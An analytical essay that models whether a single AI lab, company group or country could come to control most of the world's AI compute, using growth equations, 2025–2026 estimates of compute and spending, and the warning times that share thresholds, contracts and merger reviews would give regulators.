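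Even a country with more than half would lose a lot by cutting off trade, since no country can make advanced chips on its own. Davidson thinks it might accept that loss because it would grow fast enough to soon recover it. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

Davidson is more convinced by another objection, that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their technology abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. To stop this, the government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short term. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to. He thinks the most likely way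 to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

### Kokotajlo's stronger claim

In the comments on the Forethought essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that the spread of technology would matter much less. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it was six months ahead in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research and improve extremely quickly, and if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He argued that people take months or years to study and copy a new product, so if the leader was advancing 100 times faster than normal, the copy would be out of date before it was finished. Leaks would also become rarer because fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

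Davidson replied that the other countries would have AI too, and that copying is easier than inventing. But he accepted that a six-month lead might be too large for them to close. He roughly estimated that such a lead could be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

They disagreed more about companies that the leader can't easily replace, such as ASML and TSMC. Davidson thought these companies could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, and expected that rebuilding ASML's production from its suppliers' parts would take many months.

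Kokotajlo began with an example in which Israel is six months ahead and has 5% of the world's compute, while the United States has more than ten times as much. He immediately dropped the example because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with that much compute. So even on his view, a lead in technology may not last if a rival has far more chips.

### From economic output to chips

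Davidson's argument is about economic output, and it applies to AI compute only if the leader can use its lead to get more chips. A laboratory with the best model still needs money for more chips and someone willing to sell or rent them.

Davidson briefly describes how the first company to automate AI research could get far ahead and then buy up most of the world's AI compute, either because investors prefer it or because its algorithms get more out of each chip. Buying the compute is only an early stage of his scenario. The company would then have to build more than $400 trillion of physical capital before its rivals caught up, and he considers it unlikely that one company would outgrow the world. A majority of AI compute is a much smaller goal, so a company could reach it even if the rest of the scenario didn't happen.

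The trade objection matters more for compute than for countries, because no laboratory has close to half of the world's AI compute. If all the others work together, a leader with less than half can't rely on its size to outgrow them. The growth advantage from size could protect an actor's existing majority, but it could create one only while the actor's rivals remain divided.

### An example with three actors

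Suppose three actors have 40%, 30% and 30% of the world's AI compute. Each actor's logarithmic growth rate is proportional to the square root of its size, so an actor four times as large grows at twice the rate. The leader's rate starts at 1.0 a year, equivalent to multiplying its compute by 2.7 annually. Each rival's rate starts at √(30/40), or 0.87 a year, equivalent to multiplying by 2.4.

Equations that connect growth to the current level are the standard way to model feedback, as Toby Ord notes. For an actor with starting size x₀ and starting growth rate g, this one gives:

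**x(t) = x₀ / (1 − g × t/2)²**

The leader reaches one half when it is as large as both rivals together:

**40/(1 − 0.5t)² = 60/(1 − 0.433t)²**

Taking the square root of both sides and solving for t gives 1.25 years. If all three kept their starting growth rates, the leader would need ln(60/40)/(1 − 0.866), or 3.0 years. The gap in growth rates widens as follows (own calculation):

| Years from the start | Leader's growth rate | Each rival's growth rate | Leader's share |
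|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 42% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.53 | 46% |
| 1.25 | 2.67 | 1.89 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 57% |

The leader is always about 3.7 months ahead of each rival. That lead makes it a third larger than either of them at the start and twice as large after 1.25 years.

The equation can't hold for long, because it gives the leader infinite compute after two years. Even over the first 1.25 years, the world total would have to grow by an average of 4x a year, well above the current 2.5x to 3x. If chip makers could keep the world total growing no faster than its starting rate, and all three actors slowed down in proportion, the leader would reach half of the world total after 1.9 years. More than half of the time saved would therefore remain even if chip production didn't accelerate.

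The result also depends on how strongly growth responds to size, for which there is no good estimate. The table keeps the leader's starting rate at 1.0 (own calculation):

| Growth rate is proportional to | Years if starting rates last | Years with feedback, world growth stays at its starting rate | Years with feedback, no limit on world growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, as in Davidson's model | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
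| Square root of size | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Fourth root of size | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

These times all assume that the two rivals stay separate. If the rivals combine into one actor, they hold 60% of the compute, and under the square-root rule their growth rate starts at 1.22, compared with the leader's 1.0. Because the larger actor grows faster, the leader's share falls from 40% to 29% within a year (own calculation).

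AI companies already pool some resources without merging. For example, Anthropic's deals with Google and SpaceX let it grow faster than its own size would allow.

### What could produce this feedback

A feedback loop can speed up the whole industry without helping the leader more than anyone else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model how automated research speeds up further research and how the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors is enough to produce a singularity within six years, but we can't infer from this result who would get the chips.

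If AI helps Nvidia design a better chip and Nvidia sells it to everyone, world compute grows faster but each actor's share of it stays the same. Google could more easily keep such a gain for itself because it designs its own chips and has its own AI laboratory, but it also sells chips to Anthropic.

AI could also help companies plan and build data centers faster, but many delays have other causes, such as local opposition, which a better model wouldn't remove. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

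Revenue is the most direct route, since a laboratory that earns more can rent existing chips without waiting for a new factory.

Delays weaken all of these loops. Suppose each of the three actors in the example keeps its starting growth rate until a delay has passed, after which its growth rate depends on its size that long ago. With a one-year delay, the leader reaches half after 2.2 years instead of 1.25. With a two-year delay, it needs 2.7 years, only about four months less than with no feedback (own calculation). Chip factories take at least two years to build, so better chip design or faster factory construction would do little for a leader already this close to half. These improvements would matter more for an actor that starts further back.

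### Evidence from 2026

The most detailed evidence is about AI research rather than chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. They estimate that for that to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

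The threshold comes from two other estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort seems to produce about the same percentage improvement in efficiency. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. Each point therefore has to add 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort for the loop to sustain itself.

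The actual gain per point seems to be at most 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold.

They also see signs that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though this measures how much OpenAI uses its models rather than how much faster its research goes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* cautions that there are limits to how much research can run in parallel. If so, a laboratory with twice the compute would make less than twice the progress.

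The calculation leaves out the loop in which better models bring in more revenue and revenue buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening at individual companies. In their model, they assume that a company can buy more chips without raising the price much. That is reasonable for a small buyer but not for a laboratory that wants half of the world's new compute, so the loop would probably weaken as the laboratory approached a majority.

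They also point out that investors pay for most of the laboratories' spending. This could speed up the feedback, because investors can respond to a promising model before it earns anything. Investors could also help the runner-up if they expect it to catch up.

So far, the larger laboratories have not grown faster than the smaller ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic had about half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024. If growth followed the square-root rule, Anthropic's compute would have grown about 2.7x in 2025 while OpenAI's grew 4.5x (own calculation). Anthropic's compute actually grew 5.7x by Epoch AI's uncertain estimates, and its cloud spending also grew slightly faster than OpenAI's that year. DeepMind started 2025 with twice as much compute as Anthropic but grew more slowly.

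One year of data on three laboratories can't rule out that being larger helps a laboratory grow faster, especially since a small company can more easily multiply its compute. But the data fit better with an advantage that comes from good models and fast-growing revenue, which a smaller rival can also have. Until the largest laboratory starts to pull away from the next largest, there is little reason to assume that the growth gap will widen by itself.

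## Which actor and which growth rates decide the date

Much of the disagreement about when one actor will use most of the world's AI compute comes from different assumptions about which companies count as one actor and how much faster that actor's compute grows than the world's. People who agree about chip supply, contracts and financing can still give dates many years apart if they disagree on these two assumptions.

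### Who counts as one actor

The table starts from Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, with 16 million H100e operating worldwide. In every row, the actor grows 4x a year and the world total starts out growing 3x (own calculation):

| Actor | Share in December 2025 | Years to one half, world total keeps growing 3x | Date in that case | Years to one half, everyone else keeps growing at their first-year rate |
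|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7% | 6.6 | Summer 2032 | 8.0 |
| OpenAI | 11% | 5.3 | Spring 2031 | 6.4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 3.5 | Mid-2029 | 4.1 |
| The five largest laboratories | 38% | 0.9 | December 2026 | 0.9 |

So a forecaster who says 2026 and one who says 2031 may agree about everything except whose compute to add up.

The 4x rate is reasonable for the five as a group, at least for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had about 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and SpaceXAI about 203,000. Together with the other three, they had nearly 1.5 million, and this total grew about 4.2x to 6.1 million by the end of 2025 (own calculation). SpaceXAI probably grew more slowly in 2026, because SpaceX started renting out part of its compute.

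But the five laboratories aren't a single actor. Here, chips belong to the same actor if one management can move them from one job to another. OpenAI can take chips away from ChatGPT and give them to its researchers. It can't reassign Anthropic's chips, and Epoch AI notes that it may not be able to reassign even the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. The five laboratories' combined share is a good measure of how much of the world's compute goes to frontier AI and how much room that share has left to grow, but it doesn't mean that any one actor can outmatch everyone else.

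Rentals between the laboratories change how much compute each one has, but not the total for the five. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 280,000 H100e and SpaceXAI lost the same amount. Google has also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the five were a single actor, they wouldn't have to pay each other such prices.

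When rivals merge, they become one actor with a larger share immediately, even if neither adds any compute. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, in 2026. Cursor's team now develops models with SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI will probably count their compute together. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the new company would reach half of the world's AI compute 1.8 years earlier than OpenAI alone at the table's growth rates. At the end of 2025, though, even a merger of all five actors would not have produced a majority, because together they had only 38%.

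A government could also make rival companies act as one, without changing who owns them, by deciding what their chips are used for. Safety rules or export controls wouldn't be enough, because the companies would still choose their own projects. The United States is the only plausible candidate, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely through cloud services. An American order would therefore also have to displace foreign customers. The growth formulas can't give a date for this, because the majority would come from a political decision.

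### How world growth changes the date

An actor that starts with 20% of the world's compute and grows 4x a year reaches half after these times (own calculation):

| World growth per year | Years to one half |
|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.9 |
| 2.7x | 2.3 |
| 3x | 3.2 |
| 3.3x | 4.8 |
| 3.7x | 11.8 |
| 4.1x | never |

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's best-known estimate of world growth, 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. That interval is too wide to settle the date, because the actor reaches a majority in a little over two years at the low end and loses share every year at the high end.

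The wider range of world growth rates probably makes the date look more uncertain than it is, because the trend behind it includes the surge of 2023. Newer data support world growth of 2.5x to 3x a year, which narrows the wait to 1.9–3.2 years, but only if the actor keeps growing 4x a year while the world slows down. If a chip shortage slows both in proportion, with the world falling from 3x to 2.6x and the actor from 4x to about 3.5x, the wait is still 3.2 years (own calculation). A forecaster who lowers only the world's growth rate is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the actor outbids everyone else for scarce chips.

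The actor's own growth is just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2025 growth at 4.5x by one method and 3.2x by another. If the world's AI compute grows 3x a year, OpenAI alone would pass half of the total in less than four years at the first rate and in more than twenty at the second (own calculation).

Errors in the starting share matter less. If the actor's compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, starting from 15% instead of 20% delays the majority by exactly one year. The actor's share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it rises from 15% to 20% in the first year.

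A longer delay between selling chips and switching them on would raise each share by at most the same factor of 4/3, so it could bring the fixed-total dates in the first table forward by at most one year. The 90% interval for OpenAI's own compute gives 4.5 to 6.4 years to reach a majority (own calculation). Measuring today's shares better would therefore move OpenAI's date by about a year in either direction, while measuring growth better could move it by decades.

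### Counting owners instead of users

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% in late 2025. Their odds therefore rose from 1.70 (63/37) to 2.45 (71/29), an increase of 44% in one and three quarter years, or a growth ratio of about 1.23 a year (own calculation).

Google owns the most AI compute, about a quarter of the world total, and most of it is in its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its odds, the ratio of its compute to everyone else's, are therefore about 1/3. If those odds grew 23% a year, the group's pace, Google would reach half of the total after ln 3 / ln 1.23, or 5.3 years, in the spring of 2031.

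This date depends on small differences between estimates. Epoch AI relies heavily on analysts' public figures and says its ownership data can't replace the industry's private research. If the five had owned 65% of the world's AI compute in early 2024, the growth ratio would be 1.17 and Google would need 7.0 years to reach a majority (own calculation).

Google may also have grown faster than the group. Epoch AI estimates that it owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later, raising its share of all the AI compute sold from about 20% to 25%. The growth ratio for that year is about 1.35, and if it held, Google would have a majority in 3.7 years. But Google took about 28% of the compute sold in 2025, and if it kept taking 28%, its share would level off there and never reach half (own calculation).

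The two projections differ only in whether Google's share of additions keeps rising. One year of data isn't enough to choose between them, and the errors in the two fleet estimates are large enough that Google may not have gained any share in 2025.

Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute, by contrast, had fallen over time to just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the five American companies, according to Epoch AI. (The estimate of about 10% cited earlier also comes from Epoch AI, and either figure is far from half.) To get from 5% to half in five years, the ratio of Chinese companies' compute to everyone else's combined would have to grow 1.8-fold every year (own calculation).

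The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite export controls. That is at most about a tenth of what Chinese companies officially owned a year later (own calculation), and Epoch AI thinks it would take millions of smuggled chips to close much of the gap. Domestic construction isn't closing it yet either. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Rented compute is harder to estimate, and it could make the share of the world's AI compute that China uses noticeably higher than the share it owns.

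### What spending says about growth

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that spending on compute grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the 4x growth rate. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose 3.8x, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). For the first nine months, Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026) gives a rise of $14.4 billion, or 329%. Subtracting the first half leaves about $2.0 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is 4.8 times as much (own calculation).

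Suppose each company's capacity grew at the same rate as its spending from December 2025, 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. If the world total also grew 3x a year, OpenAI's share would stay at 11%, and Anthropic's would have to reach 39% for the two to pass half of the total. That would take 5.8 years, instead of the 3.5 in the first table. If the world total grew only 2.6x a year, it would take 3.4 years (own calculation).

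But capacity doesn't follow spending that closely. OpenAI's spending rose 2.4x from 2024 to 2025, while its capacity grew 3.2x or 4.5x, depending on the method. Part of the difference is timing, because annual spending covers the whole year while capacity is measured at the end of it. Anthropic, for example, spent $2.5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that by the end of the year it was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year.

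Prices can have the opposite effect. Google's rental from SpaceX costs about $4.50 an hour per H100e, compared with $1.30–1.60 on typical contracts in August 2025 (own calculation from Epoch AI's figures). Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but when demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

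Suppose a laboratory's spending rises from $10 billion one year to $40 billion the next. At constant prices, its compute quadruples. But if $10 billion of the increase goes to compute that costs three times as much, that $10 billion buys what $3.33 billion normally would, and the laboratory's compute grows only 3.33x. If the world's compute grows 3x a year, an actor starting from 20% would need 8.7 years to reach half at the lower rate, instead of 3.2 (own calculation).

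The cloud companies' investment is an even less direct measure. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put it at nearly $700 billion for 2026, but some of that pays for maintenance, or for leases and power contracts that won't provide compute until later.

About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times, and nearly all of its commitments are for computing. Anthropic spent about $21 billion on compute in the twelve months to September 2026, so the contracts alone imply that its spending will grow roughly 3.3x next year (own calculation). It is less certain whether the capacity will arrive on time.

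### Observations that would decide between the three views

To pass half of the world's AI compute within a few years, OpenAI and Anthropic have to take a quickly rising share of additions. That share has to level off below half if their growth converges with the industry's first. Estimates for the end of 2026 probably won't be precise enough to show which is happening. If the world's operating compute triples to 48 million H100e, the two laboratories would end the year with about 12.5 million if they take 30% of additions, as Patel expects, and with 9.7 million if they take 21%, as in 2025. That difference is about as large as the error in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone.

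The gap should be obvious a year later. If the world's compute triples again, the two would have about 56 million H100e with 45% of the 2027 additions, but only 30 million if their share is still 21% (own calculation).

The growth ratio would have to rise to show that a lead feeds on itself. A rising share of additions isn't enough, because an actor with a constant growth ratio also takes a larger share every year. By Epoch AI's estimates, the pair's ratio in 2025 was about 1.7 using OpenAI's power figures and 1.3 using its spending (own calculation). Because the starting ratio is so uncertain, it will take at least two more years of data to see a trend.

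Comparing the two laboratories could give an earlier answer. So far Anthropic, the smaller one, is growing faster, which counts against the idea that size itself brings growth. If capacity followed spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in the spring of 2027 (own calculation). If Anthropic then kept pulling away, the case for feedback would be stronger. If OpenAI or another rival caught up again, that would suggest the advantage goes to whoever has the most popular model at the time.

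Revenue is the best early sign of convergence, because it is reported every quarter and pays for later compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third, according to Income Magazine. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearly saturated. But 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7x a year. Revenue has to grow 41% a quarter to keep pace with compute spending that grows 4x a year, and 27% to match the 2.6x annual growth in world compute (own calculation). Several quarters below 27% would be good evidence for convergence, unless investors made up the difference.

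Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter is weaker evidence because, according to Hindustan Times, it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion despite the expensive short-term compute.

The most useful new data would be each laboratory's IT power capacity at the end of each year. Anthropic's prospectus gives no capacity in gigawatts and no breakdown of compute by chip type, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially and may list its shares in 2027. If both laboratories published these figures, outsiders could calculate their growth ratios without guessing at rental prices or relying on one competitor's estimate of the other.

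## How much warning a share threshold gives

A regulator or rival could decide in advance to act once any actor reaches a threshold share of the world's AI compute. The threshold's usefulness depends on its warning time, which is how long the actor then takes to reach a majority. The formulas for the time to one half give this warning time, with the threshold as the starting share.

In Epoch AI's illustration, one actor's compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. If the total keeps growing at that rate, the actor reaches half of the total 2.4 years after it reaches 25%, 1.4 years after one third and about nine months after 40%. If everyone else's compute keeps growing 2.75x a year instead, the times are 2.9 years, 1.85 years and 13 months (own calculation). If the total grows 3x a year, raising the warning threshold from 25% to one third shortens the warning by exactly one year.

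### What late estimates cost

Nobody outside the companies can react to a share before somebody estimates it. Epoch AI published its estimates of who owned the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 on 6 April 2026, about three months later. Its first estimates of who used them followed on 3 September, according to Epoch AI's changelog, which makes a reporting lag of eight months. This table shows how much warning is left, in months (own calculation):

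| Alarm share | Warning time, world total keeps growing 3x | Left after a 3-month lag | Left after an 8-month lag | Warning time, everyone else keeps growing 2.75x | Left after an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29 | 26 | 21 | 35 | 27 |
| One third | 17 | 14 | 9 | 22 | 14 |
| 40% | 9 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| 45% | 4 | 1 | none | 6 | none |

An alarm at 40% of use could give only one month's warning before the actor reaches half, because the actor keeps growing while analysts work on the estimate. When they publish a share of 40%, the actor already has about 48%, and if they published a share above 41%, the actor would already have passed half. If the world total grew 2.6x a year instead of 3x, the actor would get from 40% to half in six months, and the alarm would come too late (own calculation).

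Later editions may take less than eight months, since Epoch AI had to develop its method for the first one. In May, less than five months after the end of the year, it had already published rougher estimates for the same date. But the use estimates cover only one date a year, in December. An actor that passes one third in January would first appear above it in the estimate for that December. With an eight-month lag, that estimate would come out about 20 months after the actor passed one third, and by then the actor would have had a majority for three months. The ownership estimates are quarterly, so the gaps between them are much shorter.

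The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 28% below the median to 25% above it. With the same proportional error, the true share behind an estimate of 40% could be between 29% and 50%, so the true warning time could be anywhere from zero to almost two years (own calculation).

### Working back from the time needed

It makes more sense to decide how much time a response needs and calculate the alarm share from that. With a for the actor's growth factor and T for the world's, the fixed-total formula gives the alarm share for a lead of L years:

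**alarm share = 0.5 × (T/a)^L**

If an actor's compute grows 4x a year and the world total grows 3x, two years of warning require an alarm at a 28% share. Adding an eight-month reporting lag lowers the alarm share to 23%, and also allowing for a wait of up to a year between estimates lowers it to 17% (own calculation). OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% at the end of 2025, so an alarm set at 17% that treated them as one actor would already have gone off. If everyone else's compute instead keeps growing 2.75x a year, the alarm share is 1/(1 + (4/2.75)^L), where L is the warning time plus any lag, in years. This gives 32% without the reporting lag and 27% with it.

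Two years is a reasonable time to allow for a response. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That is about 18 months after the signing, not counting the time legislators needed to write and pass the bill.

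The audits are also a mild measure. They check whether companies follow their own plans for preventing catastrophes, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), and they don't limit anyone's compute. A law limiting compute would probably face more opposition and lawsuits. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will probably put AI regulation near the top of their agenda in January. If Congress passed a law in the summer of 2027 with the same 18-month delay, it would take effect around the end of 2028, when Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have a majority.

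Rivals can't respond much faster than governments. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a competitor that ordered more compute in response to an alarm would probably wait about that long for most of it.

A rule that already exists when the actor reaches the alarm share saves most of this time. Under SB 315, a developer that first qualifies after the audits have begun has only 90 days until the duty applies to it. The table gives the alarm shares for three response times, with an eight-month reporting lag included (own calculation):

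| Time needed to respond | Actor 3.5x, world 3x | Actor 4x, world 3x | Actor 4x, world 2.6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, with a rule already in place | 43% | 38% | 34% |
| 18 months, as in Illinois | 36% | 27% | 20% |
| 2 years | 33% | 23% | 16% |

A lower alarm threshold gives more warning, but actors that never reach half will set it off more often. Counting the compute it owns, Google would already have set off an alarm at 23%, although its share would level off at 28% if it kept its 2025 share of additions. An actor that starts at 20% and whose growth advantage halves every two years would set off alarms at 25%, one third and 40%, then level off at 42%. If each alarm led to a costly intervention, governments would soon have reason to ignore the alarms.

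### Watching additions instead of the stock

An actor's share of additions gives an earlier warning than its share of the stock. At any moment the actor's stock grows at the logarithmic rate ln a and the world's at ln T, so the actor's share of additions is its share of the stock multiplied by ln a / ln T. At 4x and 3x, this multiplier is 1.26. The actor therefore takes half of all new compute when it has just under 40% of the stock. It then needs this long to reach half of the stock:

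**lead of the additions signal = ln(ln a / ln T) / ln(a/T)**

This comes to about ten months, and the result is nearly the same if everyone else keeps growing 2.75x a year (own calculation).

In practice, analysts measure additions over a period, which shortens the warning. Quarterly figures would show the actor with more than half of additions about eight months before it had a majority of the total, and figures for the past twelve months would show this only about five months before (own calculation). With an eight-month reporting lag, the twelve-month figure would arrive after the actor had its majority. Additions give useful warning only if someone measures them often and publishes the results quickly.

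A threshold set at half of new compute has the advantage that it would probably raise few false alarms, because an actor's share of new compute normally has to pass half before its share of the total stock can. An actor that levels off at 42% of the stock because it keeps taking 42% of new compute would never trigger it.

But additions are harder to measure than the stock. They are the difference between two uncertain totals, so an error in either total is a larger share of additions than of the total itself. Epoch AI's two methods for OpenAI differ by 6% on its compute at the end of 2025 but by 20% on what it added that year. A single data center can also distort a quarterly figure. If the world adds 33 million H100e in a year, a new 1 GW site full of Nvidia's GB200 chips makes up about 15% of an average quarter's additions (own calculation). A laboratory could account for more than half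 of additions in one quarter because two or three big sites opened together, then drop below half in the next.

### Contracts as a signal

A laboratory's contracts can show how much compute it will add before that compute arrives. If it signs for capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and its share of additions passes half ten months before its share of the stock does, its contracts could show the coming majority 22 to 28 months ahead (own calculation). That would be enough time for an audit law like the one in Illinois, whereas an alarm at 40% of use would not give enough.

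Some contracts become public almost immediately. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of the year, and one with Google and Broadcom for another 5 GW, starting in 2027. It gave no further schedule for the remaining 9 GW. If all of it arrived in 2027, it would be 18% of the 50 GW that Patel expects the world to add that year. If it were spread evenly over five years, the 1.8 GW arriving each year would be less than 4% of that 50 GW (own calculation).

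Anthropic's prospectus gives more detail on its compute contracts, but in dollars. The roughly $70 billion due within twelve months would cover most of next year's compute spending, even if that spending grows 4x again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the prospectus version of 10 November shows $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. That leaves an average of $117 billion a year after the first year, about a third of what another year of 4x growth would require (own calculation). The contracts are therefore a good guide only to the next year, since Anthropic will probably sign more for later years.

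Published totals can also be confusing because they may count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares a Reuters estimate of at least $518 billion over a decade with a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion, which includes potential spending as well as firm commitments. Someone reading only the headlines could conclude that Anthropic's total grew by half in the month between the two reports, which isn't necessarily true.

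Outsiders may also learn of contracts late. According to UA.News, Anthropic had signed agreements worth $417 billion by the end of 2025. Some of these deals were already public, but Anthropic disclosed the total only in its October 2026 prospectus, about ten months later. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential. Analysts also need to know what everyone else has ordered to turn contracts into a share of additions. Patel, who follows these contracts for a living, expects the two laboratories to have a much larger share in 2027 than their reported plans imply.

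Signed contracts can also fall through, though some are hard to escape. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and must pay the difference if it uses less. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement. Reuters found that about 80% of the earlier $518 billion was similarly binding. But an obligation to pay doesn't guarantee that the chips arrive on time, and Anthropic warns of delayed grid connections, lawsuits and chip shortages. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, Anthropic might have to pass some of its capacity on to others to meet its payments.

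Satellite images can show whether the promised data centers are going up. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a page about the site that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, dates the start of construction to April 2024 and the first 100,000 H100e to early September. That gave observers a little over four months' notice, less than usual because the builders converted an existing factory. Epoch AI updated the page in June 2026, one day after the latest image, so the reporting lag for a single site can be short. But its survey of data centers covered less than half of the world's AI compute in September, and images don't show whose models the chips run.

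### When the share jumps

These warning times assume that an actor's share rises smoothly. A merger, a seizure or a large lease can take an actor from below the alarm share to a majority in one step. For example, if two companies with 26% each merged, they would have 52%, though neither would have set off an alarm at 28%.

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is a small, real example of existing compute changing users. Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May 2026 and expected access within the month. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site's 276,000 H100e by 1 June. A mid-June satellite image shows no major changes at the site since February, even though the chips had a new user.

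The lease barely changed world shares of compute. If Anthropic's compute was growing 4x a year, it had about 2.1 million H100e by the end of May, so the lease added 13%, or roughly one month of normal growth. If world compute was growing 3x a year, the lease amounted to about 1% of the total. An actor relying on leases alone would need 17 such data centers to go from 40% to 50% of a world total of 48 million H100e (own calculation). Few owners have that much compute to offer, so a jump of that size is more likely to come from a merger or a government.

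Leases can also end quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the original agreement at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but it could end much sooner under the 90-day notice clause. A laboratory could both gain and lose a majority through a lease like this between two year-end estimates.

Mergers usually give more notice, because companies announce them before completing them and competition authorities often have to approve them. SpaceX announced its merger with xAI in February 2026 (Oladimeji, 2026). That deal put xAI's whole fleet under a new parent company but created no larger share, because SpaceX had no other leading AI laboratory. Regulators could prepare for a merger that would create a larger share by calculating the combined shares of the largest actors in advance. They would need new estimates as soon as a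 deal was announced, since the next yearly edition could be more than a year away.

A government might seize compute without warning. No share threshold can help, because the government's own share beforehand may be close to zero.

### A fixed line or one that depends on growth

The simplest threshold is one fixed share for everyone, such as 25%. Companies know it in advance, and nobody has to agree on a forecast. But the amount of warning it gives varies widely with growth rates. When the world total grows 3x a year, an actor at 25% takes 4.5 years to reach half if its compute grows 3.5x a year, and 2.4 years if it grows 4x. If its compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 2.6x, it takes only 1.6 years (own calculation).

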